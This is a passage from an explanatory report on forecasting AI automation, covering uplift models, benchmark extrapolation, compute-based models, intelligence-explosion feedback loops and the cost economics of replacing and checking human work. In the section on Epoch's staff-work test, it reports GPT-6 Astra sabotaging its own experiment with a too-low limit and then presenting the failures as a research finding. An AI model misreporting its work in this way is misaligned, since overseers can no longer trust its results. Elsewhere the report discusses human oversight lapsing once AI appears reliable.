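Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

Uplift minus one is the ratio of time saved to time still needed. If AI saves a share $s$ of the time that a piece of coding used to take, the uplift is $1/(1-s)$, and subtracting one gives $s/(1-s)$. The model assumes that this ratio doubles every five months. An uplift of 2x saves half the engineers' time, and 20x saves 95% of it.

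The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Threshold is 10x | 16 | Late 2027 |
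| Threshold is 32x | 25 | Autumn 2028 |

The date depends most directly on the doubling time. Raising the doubling time from five months to ten doubles the wait, whereas lowering today's uplift from 2x to 1.5x adds only five months. Even an uplift of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, delays the Automated Coder by only about two years. The 1.04x figure is the bottom of a range from a METR study, which METR thought underestimated the uplift because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

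The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift. Their estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities, and then to five months, partly in deference to other researchers who expected slower growth.

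Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would not explain the trend unless the bias had grown. It may have grown, since people could become more enthusiastic as their tools improve. METR (2026) criticised a survey of employees that Anthropic used in a February risk report. It cited the survey's small sample and framing, as well as earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

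Outside measurements are also imprecise. An 11-week METR investigation, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. It measures how fast models improve, which depends on more than coding, so it cannot directly confirm an uplift of 2x.

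The group's full model also includes changes in computing power and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. The group's forecasts have moved quickly. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With Halstead's inputs, the model produced 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead considered overconfident. Lifland also expects later dates than the model produces, to allow for unknown flaws in it.

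Kokotajlo was more confident than before because the forecasts from time horizons, revenue and uplift gave almost the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because one person chose the inputs for all three forecasts. The group also acknowledges that its members could have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

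All these dates assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. The group adopted this rule in August, after finding that its members had not treated possible slowdowns consistently. A median of mid-2028 therefore means that the Automated Coder has an even chance of existing by then if nothing holds progress back. Accounting for possible delays from regulation or a war would make the date later.

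An Automated Coder would also do only one kind of work. The group's next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That definition is closer to HLMI, but it leaves out physical work and sets no limit on cost. In April, the group moved its median forecasts for this milestone about a year and a half earlier.

### The pace of AI 2027

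The AI Futures Project also checks its expectations against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, in which AI companies automate coding and then AI research. The group compares events with the scenario's predictions and calculates how fast they are unfolding relative to it. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August its estimate was roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

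This is useful because few forecasters write down enough detail for anyone to check their predictions. The group also lists its misses. China has not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey that the group chose to measure public attention to AI has shown no change. But the percentage is hard to interpret, because the group removed some older predictions from the calculation for the August update. It had also lowered its estimate of the uplift at the scenario's starting point, which made progress on that measure look much slower.

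A good match with events so far also cannot confirm the later part of the scenario, where AI systems take over the research. The predictions already tested are mostly about test scores, company finances and coding tools, and they could all be right even if research turned out to be much harder to automate.

### From test scores to jobs

AI systems can score highly on tests like these and still automate very little work, partly because the scores depend so much on which tasks are chosen. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks. The same model, with less computing effort, passed only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests contain economically valuable computer work, but GDPval consists mostly of writing and research, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and multimedia projects. Either score alone could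 have misled someone about how much office work AI could do.

Presentation can also affect the results. The Decoder noted that GPT-5 scored much better on GDPval tasks requiring structured formats such as spreadsheets than on those requiring plain text, and suggested that neat layout had probably swayed the graders.

The tests are easier than real jobs because their instructions are clear. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide the brief and necessary files at the start, so the AI system never has to ask a client what they want or find out that two managers want different things. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI systems with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, with workers spending more time delegating to AI and checking its work. The Remote Labor Index is more realistic in this respect because it uses freelance projects, and real freelancers often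 start with little more than a brief.

Epoch AI tested AI systems on its own staff's work, which required gathering context and making judgements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result, so the systems did not do 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not produce an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The time a person spends catching such mistakes reduces what the company saves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that those newer models had not met Epoch's standard by November either.

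Still, a system can fail at a task for years and then suddenly replace people at it once its work no longer needs revision. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch had begun to automate it.

Employees also learn on the job. After a year with a company, an engineer knows why an old part of the software looks strange and whom to ask about it. METR's tasks don't require this knowledge, so its horizons are closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in the same time. In the test at Epoch, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of the organisation's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. AI systems have partial substitutes for experience. For instance, OpenAI's coding tool lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long project. But a test made of separate projects cannot show whether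 an AI system would improve at a job over a year, as a person would.

Progress has been much slower in physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. Each year over the past fifty years, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to learn half of what remains.

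That historical rate may be a poor guide now that general-purpose AI models can control robots. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded at 64.9% of simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A robot in a real kitchen or hospital has to deal with much more variety than one in a simulation. Forecasters must therefore choose whether to extrapolate from the long record of slow progress in real robots or from the short record of fast progress in simulation, and the resulting dates are decades apart.

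Test scores also have a ceiling. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. Another doubling would take it to 83% in early 2027, and the one after that to 165%, which is impossible. We can instead extrapolate the ratio of projects passed to projects failed, as the uplift model does with the ratio of time saved to time still needed. This ratio rose from 0.026 to 0.70, doubling about every two and a half months. If that continued, the score would reach 90% around August 2027 and 99% around May 2028.

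The two methods fit the past year about equally well, so the scores alone cannot show which is right. They also cannot show whether progress will stall at 60% because the remaining projects need abilities that current systems lack. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores on GDPval, which started much higher, have risen roughly in a straight line. An S-shaped curve would produce both patterns, since it looks exponential near the bottom and almost straight in the middle.

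Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would only mean that AI could match the original freelancers on those 240 projects. The projects come from 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. Scale Labs left out physical labour, projects whose results take months to judge, and work that involves dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service.

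## Models that turn computing power into automated work

Extrapolating a test score assumes that whatever has been improving AI will continue to improve it. Other models start from one of the main causes of that improvement, compute, which means the computing resources used to train and run AI systems. These models estimate how much compute it would take to train a system that can do people's work, and when someone could afford it.

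### Biological anchors

The first influential model of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), better known as Bio Anchors. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, roughly defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much compute such a system would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology. If a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 32 years, which is one low estimate of the computation needed to learn to think like an adult. The highest estimate, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, is the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Estimates for training an artificial neural network comparable to a brain fall between the two. These depend on the horizon length, which is how long the network has to "think"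 about each example it learns from. Going from ten seconds to a month raises the requirement about 100,000-fold. Cotra spread 90% of the probability over these estimates and, as Epoch AI explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

Someone can train the system once

$$S(t)\times H(t)\times D(t)\ \ge\ C^*$$

Here $C^*$ is the number of operations training would take with 2020 algorithms, $D$ is the dollars spent on the largest training run, $H$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $S$ is the factor by which better algorithms have increased what each operation achieves since 2020. The product on the left is called effective compute.

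For example, suppose $C^*$ is 10<sup>36</sup>, and the largest run in 2022 took 3×10<sup>24</sup> operations and cost $10 million. Effective compute then has to grow about 300-billion-fold. If spending on a single run eventually reaches $200 billion, it grows by a factor of 20,000, and the remaining growth, about 24 doublings, has to come from better hardware and algorithms. Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every two and a half years, so together they take 30 years to provide the 24 doublings, and the system arrives in about 2052. If algorithms double in efficiency every year instead, it arrives in about 2039.

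Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the model with predicting the AI boom and being right on most of the points critics disputed. However, it considers that date no longer plausible and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. One reason the date was so late is that Cotra assumed slow progress in algorithms. Studies published between 2020 and 2024 found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, algorithms become 13 to 100 times more efficient over five years, compared with four times at Cotra's rate.

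### Davidson's takeoff model

In Bio Anchors, AI contributes nothing to its own development until the final system arrives. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes the contributions of earlier systems. Its target is AGI, defined as AI that could "readily" perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, meaning that organisations would find it profitable to use the AI and could adapt their work to it within a year if they made this a priority. The target excludes physical work and does not require anyone to have adopted the AI.

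The model repeats the same steps until AI can do everything:

1. Companies spend money on chips, on hardware research and on software research.
2. Better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets raise the effective compute in the largest training run.
3. That amount determines the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, 10<sup>32</sup> operations are enough for 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10<sup>36</sup> are enough for all of them.
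4. AI takes over those tasks, which raises both economic output and the amount of research done.
5. The extra output pays for larger training runs, and the extra research improves chips and algorithms.

The distance between 20% and 100% in step 3, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), is a factor of 10,000. The evidence for that number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times more compute to train than GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Davidson also gets a smaller estimate, about 100-fold, by "extrapolating heroically" from the finding that a 10% larger human brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold seemed plausible to Davidson.

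Step 4 matters because automating part of research speeds up all of it. If AI automates half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, which could raise output to as much as eight times its old level before the remaining human tasks hold it back. With Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years without this speedup and five years with it.

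Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median run took three years to get from 20% to 100%, and the middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date when AI could automate all cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors with the same estimates of the training compute required. One run in ten reached that point before 2030, and one in five took until at least 2070.

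### Epoch AI's GATE

Davidson had to guess how quickly investment would grow once investors realised what AI was worth, and describes those assumptions as "hacky". In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, investment instead depends on what AI would earn. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital to make people as well off as possible over time. The paper's lead author, Ege Erdil, is one of the people in the dispute described below.

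Research raises the efficiency of algorithms, $S$, according to this equation:

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the rate at which algorithms improve, and $I$ is spending on software research. Since $\lambda$ is below one, doubling the spending less than doubles the rate. The term $S^{-\phi}$ represents ideas getting harder to find. With GATE's default $\phi$ of 0.32, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 20% slower for the same spending. Hardware follows an equation of the same form, but each doubling slows further progress by only about 5%. In GATE, progress also slows as each technology nears an upper limit.

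The world's stock of effective compute, $C$, then changes as follows:

$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S}-\delta C+I_q H S$$

The first term is the gain from better algorithms, which make every installed chip more productive. The second is the loss from wear and obsolescence, about 30% a year. The third is new chips, where $I_q$ is the investment in them. Better hardware enters only through the third term, so it has no effect until factories make the new chips, and a chip factory takes about two years to build. The faster the world tries to add chips, the more each additional one costs.

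Some of this compute goes into training, and the total used to train the largest system, $C_T$, sets the share of tasks that AI can do:

$$f=f_0+(1-f_0)\,\frac{\log C_T-\log(T/10^{\Delta})}{\log T-\log(T/10^{\Delta})}$$

$T$ is the training compute at which AI can do every task, $\Delta$ is the gap in FLOP, in powers of ten, between the point where further automation begins and $T$, and $f_0$ is the share of tasks already automated. If $T$ is 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, the gap is 4 and 5% of tasks are automated at the start, no more tasks are automated until training compute reaches 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. After that, each tenfold increase automates about another 24% of tasks. Running a system for longer on each task can replace some of the training. In one of GATE's examples, running it 100 times longer has the same effect as a training run ten times larger, but the system then takes more compute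 every time someone uses it.

The remaining compute runs "digital workers", and output depends on them, on people and on ordinary capital, $K$:

$$Y=A\left(\int_0^{f}(L_i+N_i)^{\rho}\,di+\int_f^1 L_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\rho}K^{\alpha}$$

$L_i$ and $N_i$ are the human and digital workers doing task $i$, and $A$ is the general level of technology. The default for $\rho$ is −0.65. A negative value means that the tasks complement one another, so the tasks left to people limit how much automating the rest can raise output. At the default values, with capital held fixed, unlimited digital workers on half of all tasks would roughly triple output if the displaced workers moved to the other half, and double it if they could not. The planner invests part of the new output in chips and research, which starts the cycle again.

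GATE is mainly a tool for exploring scenarios. Users enter their own assumptions, and the simulator returns a path for growth, investment and the share of tasks automated. By default, it assumes that the planner knows in advance how much compute full automation will take. Users can make this amount uncertain, which tends to lower investment. GATE also assumes that training data never runs out. But it leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, which could make its growth rates too low.

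GATE also treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, so in the model, AI with enough compute can both lay bricks and write reports. Slow progress in robotics makes that doubtful, so it is safer to read GATE's dates for automating "all tasks" as dates for automating cognitive work.

### Which assumptions move the date most

Davidson's results show how much the date depends on particular assumptions. The changes in this table start from slightly different versions of the model, so they cannot be added together.

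| Change to Davidson's model | Effect on the date for all cognitive work |
|---|---|
| Median training requirement of about 10<sup>31</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>36</sup> | 2034 instead of 2043 |
| Training requirement of 10<sup>39</sup>, with a wider gap | About 6 years later |
| AI gives no help before it can do everything | About 6 years later |
| More thinking time can replace some training | About 5 years earlier |
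| Algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| Spending grows as slowly as in Bio Anchors | About 2 years later |

The training requirement matters most and has the least evidence behind it. A lower requirement brings the date forward because there is less compute to accumulate. It also shortens the time between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it.

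If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider FLOP gap makes the transition slower but brings full automation sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives much earlier and spends longer speeding up the research needed to automate the rest. In this model, someone who expects AI to transform work gradually, over a decade or more, therefore has a reason to expect full automation sooner.

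Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s. Because these models increasingly influence investment, they recommend that independent groups test them as rigorously as climate models are tested. One test is whether the link between compute and tasks holds at all. A training requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> operations might never correspond to a real training run, since work *GATE* cites found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> operations. Better algorithms would then have to make up most of the remaining gap.

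### When automated research speeds itself up

Better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. Those researchers can improve the algorithms again, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. To see which effect wins, suppose that AI does all the software research and the number of chips is fixed. The amount of research then grows in proportion to $S$, and GATE's research equation becomes

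$$\frac{\dot S}{S}\ \propto\ S^{\lambda-\phi}$$

Progress accelerates if the returns to research, $r=\lambda/\phi$, are above one, and slows down again if they are below one. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of the total research done so far had produced about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms, which would be enough for progress to accelerate. But the estimate relies on what Davidson calls shaky figures for research spending, and on measurements of progress with "massive uncertainty".

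The speed of progress matters as well as whether it accelerates. Davidson wrote in 2023 that algorithms were doubling in efficiency about once a year, and expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. The next table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first takes one month and $\lambda$ is 0.4, an estimate from the development of the chess program Stockfish.

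| Returns to research ($r$) | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8 months | 0.6 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 18 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 47 months | 12 months |

At the old pace, ten doublings would take ten years. With returns of 0.7, the software feedback loop does not sustain acceleration, but it still produces ten years of progress in a year and a half. Even with returns of 0.5, progress takes four years to fall back to its old speed. Forethought, a research organisation, gives the loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into one. These estimates can both be right because the loop can compress years of progress without sustaining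 acceleration.

The strongest reason to doubt the table is that it leaves out the compute AI researchers need to run experiments. In a simple model where a share $a$ of the returns comes from thinking and the rest from experiments on a fixed number of chips, the returns fall from $r$ to $a\times r$. Davidson's value of 1.25 for $r$ would then fall below one if thinking contributed less than 80%. The first doubling would also take longer than a month if the new researchers had to wait for chips.

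Research may also be hard to divide. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI argues in a paper that this is implausible for the enormous numbers of researchers that automation would bring. A million AI researchers cannot necessarily do in a day what a hundred could do in 27 years, because much of the work depends on earlier results. Epoch AI still concludes that automating research would probably lead to an explosion in technology, though possibly later than the standard models imply.

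Loops outside software could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop cannot. AI can design better chips, which then run more AI, and it can help build more chip factories. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-design loop could sustain acceleration alone, and about an 80% chance for the chip-factory loop. Both are slower than the software loop because they depend on construction, but they reinforce it. In the simplest two-sector version of the equations above, where all the compute goes into research, the software and hardware returns are added together. Software returns of 0.7 and hardware returns of 0.5 would each be too low to sustain acceleration alone, but their total of 1.2 would be enough.

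Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a network of research sectors and the economy that funds them. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological feedback loops between sectors, together with the economic loop in which higher output pays for more research, outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else produce a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite growth, within six years. Real growth would reach some physical limit first, so the six years are better read as the time until growth becomes far faster than anything in the past. Bottlenecks do not change the result as long as the automation of tasks advances quickly enough, but how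 quickly it will advance is disputed.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

New information from Anthropic makes raw compute look like a worse guide to capabilities than it did before. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were more capable than every earlier model, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

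The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is only about 30 times the 3×10<sup>24</sup> in the example for 2022, so a forecaster who looked only at raw compute would have expected far less improvement than there has been. The mistaken public estimates of compute also distort estimates of how much algorithms contributed. Outsiders often calculate this contribution by dividing the total improvement by the growth in compute, so they underestimate it if they overestimate compute.

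Faster algorithmic progress would make the dates much earlier. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. With everything else in the earlier example unchanged, that rate would bring the date forward from 2052 to 2030. Spending on one training run would have to reach $200 billion by then, which looks unlikely if the best models are as cheap to train as Kaplan indicates. But even if no run cost more than $10 million, the date would be about 2035.

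There are two reasons not to take these dates literally. First, they depend on the sixfold rate continuing, but at that rate algorithms would reach the upper limit in GATE's table of defaults, 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency, in just over five years (the accompanying text puts the limit at 100,000 times). Second, they are calculated by treating every algorithmic advance as a saving in compute, although some advances let AI do things that no amount of compute would have achieved with the old methods.

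Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test new algorithms. Export controls or a chip shortage could therefore slow progress, but more by limiting experiments than by limiting the size of the final training run. Policies that limit only the size of training runs would be less effective.

If most AI progress comes from algorithms, automated researchers would speed up the larger part of it, which strengthens the case for a research feedback loop. But algorithms improved while companies were also buying far more chips for experiments, and nobody has observed how quickly they improve when the number of chips stays the same.

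### Whether AI research will be automated first

People who use these models disagree mainly about whether AI will automate AI research within a few years and everything else soon afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated this in November 2026. Kokotajlo's forecasts based on coding uplift put automated coding in spring 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

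Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. Current systems need far more data than a person does to learn something new. Kokotajlo expects the automated researchers to fix weaknesses like this fairly quickly, producing AI that can learn any job from experience.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate on his podcast, came to a similar view that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, largely because AI systems did not learn on the job as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

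The argument from mathematics is that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, and that AI research has many such checks. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives examples such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found this way also tend to help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it turned out to work for images too. Patel accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos. But he expects AI that is good at AI research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

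Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Making a vague goal precise enough to optimise, without letting the AI cheat, takes data and test environments that somebody has to build. Patel replied with a study he had helped to fund, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage where a model learns from huge amounts of text, than better model designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers produce without expertise in other fields. AI that could do their job could presumably do this too. The study covers only public datasets and pre-training, so it provides little evidence about skills that nobody has written down, such as handling a difficult client.

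For the software loop to produce an explosion, AI systems would have to become many orders of magnitude more efficient at using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is not strong enough to be confident of that. If progress depends on more chips and more data, it can go no faster than companies can build the chips and collect the data, which fits a date like 2040 much better than 2029.

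Other researchers have described how the loop might stall. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, pointed out that researchers don't become 100 times more productive just because a model writes far more code than a person does. Whatever the model does worst, such as judging which results to trust, limits the pace of the work. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future, which he thought unlikely, in which AI excels at everything people can test but still disappoints in practice.

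*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) quantifies this kind of bottleneck. It estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times faster, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the human work, research also needs compute for experiments, and algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. If these estimates are right, the feedback loop already exists but is still weak.

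AI companies' forecasts are closer to Kokotajlo's. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that AI research and development would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but their companies benefit if investors believe them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also predicts that AI will automate most AI research and development within a few years, and presents preliminary evidence that an intelligence explosion could follow.

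The recent acceleration in AI capabilities does not settle the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, and Erdil's predictions for 2027 will not either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, caused the acceleration. People can invent a method like that without help from AI, so both Erdil and Kokotajlo could have expected such a jump. Erdil's 2027 predictions are AI that can beat any game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, and neither would surprise Kokotajlo.

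A better test would compare how much research AI does inside a company with how fast the company's algorithms improve, adjusting for growth in its supply of chips. If AI did ten times more of the research in 2027 and the algorithms improved only slightly faster, experiments would probably be the bottleneck, which would fit Erdil's view. If the algorithms improved several times faster on a similar number of chips, the software loop would be working. Only the companies have these figures now.

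The step from automating AI research to automating other jobs would still be untested. Kokotajlo and Patel both expect AI to become much better at learning from little data, so new models should need far less experience to learn an unfamiliar job once AI does most of the research. If models still needed thousands of recorded examples to learn each new occupation, AI research could be fully automated years before most other work.

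## When a machine does a task more cheaply than a person

An AI system that can do a job will replace people at it only if it also costs less than they do. Economists usually compare the two costs task by task. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that employers give each task to whichever is cheaper, so a machine takes a task when

$$\frac{r}{\alpha_K}<\frac{w}{\alpha_L}$$

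Here $r$ is the price of an hour of machine time, $w$ is the hourly wage, and $\alpha_K$ and $\alpha_L$ are how much of the task the machine and the worker complete in an hour. Each side is a cost per unit of output.

A paralegal who costs $60 an hour and reviews three contracts an hour costs $20 per contract. A machine that rents for $8 an hour and reviews two costs $4 per contract, so it gets the work even though it is slower. Korinek and colleagues apply this cost comparison separately each time a task is done, so AI can review some of a firm's contracts while lawyers review the others.

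### Why both costs change

Automation itself changes wages. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations, such as construction. These changes make it harder for a machine to undercut office workers and easier to undercut electricians. If employers are slow to cut wages, more office workers lose their jobs instead. The scenario is an illustration, and the researchers do not assign it a probability.

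The price of machine time can rise too. Companies can always build more chips eventually, but over a few years supply is limited and heavy demand pushes the price up. Rearranging the cost condition shows which tasks machines would then do:

$$\frac{\alpha_K}{\alpha_L}>\frac{r}{w}$$

A machine does a task more cheaply than a person when its speed advantage is greater than the ratio of its hourly price to the hourly wage. In Herbert Simon's example, computers were 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at sums and 100 times faster than stenographers at dictation. If an hour of computer time costs 50 times the hourly wage, computers do both jobs. If scarcity raises the price to 500 times the wage, computers do only the sums and people keep the dictation. Even if AI is better than people at everything, people could therefore still have paid work while compute is scarce, though perhaps at low wages.

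### Errors and checking

The basic condition assumes that the machine's work is equal to the person's. With current AI, somebody usually has to check the result, and checking can cost more than the AI does.

Suppose a firm pays a person $60 to do a job. An AI attempt costs $5, checking it costs $10, and the person does the whole job if the attempt fails. The firm spends $15 on every job, plus $60 on each failure, so the AI saves money if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking costs $40, the threshold is 75%. At Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, trying the AI first would save money if checking costs $10, but not if it costs $40.

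Some errors also get past the check. Let $p$ be the AI's success rate, $H$ the cost of having a person do the job, $A$ the cost of an AI attempt and $C$ the cost of checking it. If the check misses a share $m$ of failures, and each missed failure costs the firm $L$, the AI is worth using when

$$A+C+(1-p)\left[(1-m)H+mL\right]<H$$

The next table shows how the threshold changes. Except in the last two rows, the check catches every failure.

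| Situation | Success rate the AI needs |
|---|---|
| Original example | 25% |
| The AI is free | 17% |
| Checking costs $40 | 75% |
| Checking costs $40 and the AI is free | 67% |
| Wages halve, so the job costs $30 and checking costs $5 | 33% |
| The check misses 10% of failures, at $1,000 each | 71% |
| The check misses 10% of failures, at $10,000 each | 96% |

Cheaper AI makes little difference once checking its work is the main expense. How easily someone can tell good work from bad matters more. A programmer can run tests on code in seconds, but checking a legal opinion may mean rereading most of the cases.

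These thresholds assume that people make no mistakes. If the person would make an unnoticed $1,000 mistake in 2% of jobs, the AI would need a success rate of 62% instead of 71%. The firm could also let the AI try again after a failure. In the original example, this saves money if the second attempt has more than a 25% chance of success. That chance may be low, because AI systems tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

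When AI becomes reliable enough, checking its work costs more than it saves. If a check costs $10 and catches 90% of failures, and each uncaught failure costs $1,000, this happens once the AI succeeds about 99% of the time. A firm that considers only its own costs would then stop checking, even if the remaining errors could seriously harm other people. Much ordinary work could lose human oversight this way without anyone having shown that the AI is safe.

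### Partial and full automation

AI can also do part of a task and leave the rest to a person. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* calculates when this is cheaper than full automation for 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals. According to the paper, accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. Making a good system nearly perfect can cost far more than building the good system did, so a firm may do better to settle for the good system and pay a person to do the rest.

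To work out how much labour an imperfect system saves, the study measures the uncertainty that it removes:

$$s=\frac{U_0-U_{AI}}{U_0-U_{req}}$$

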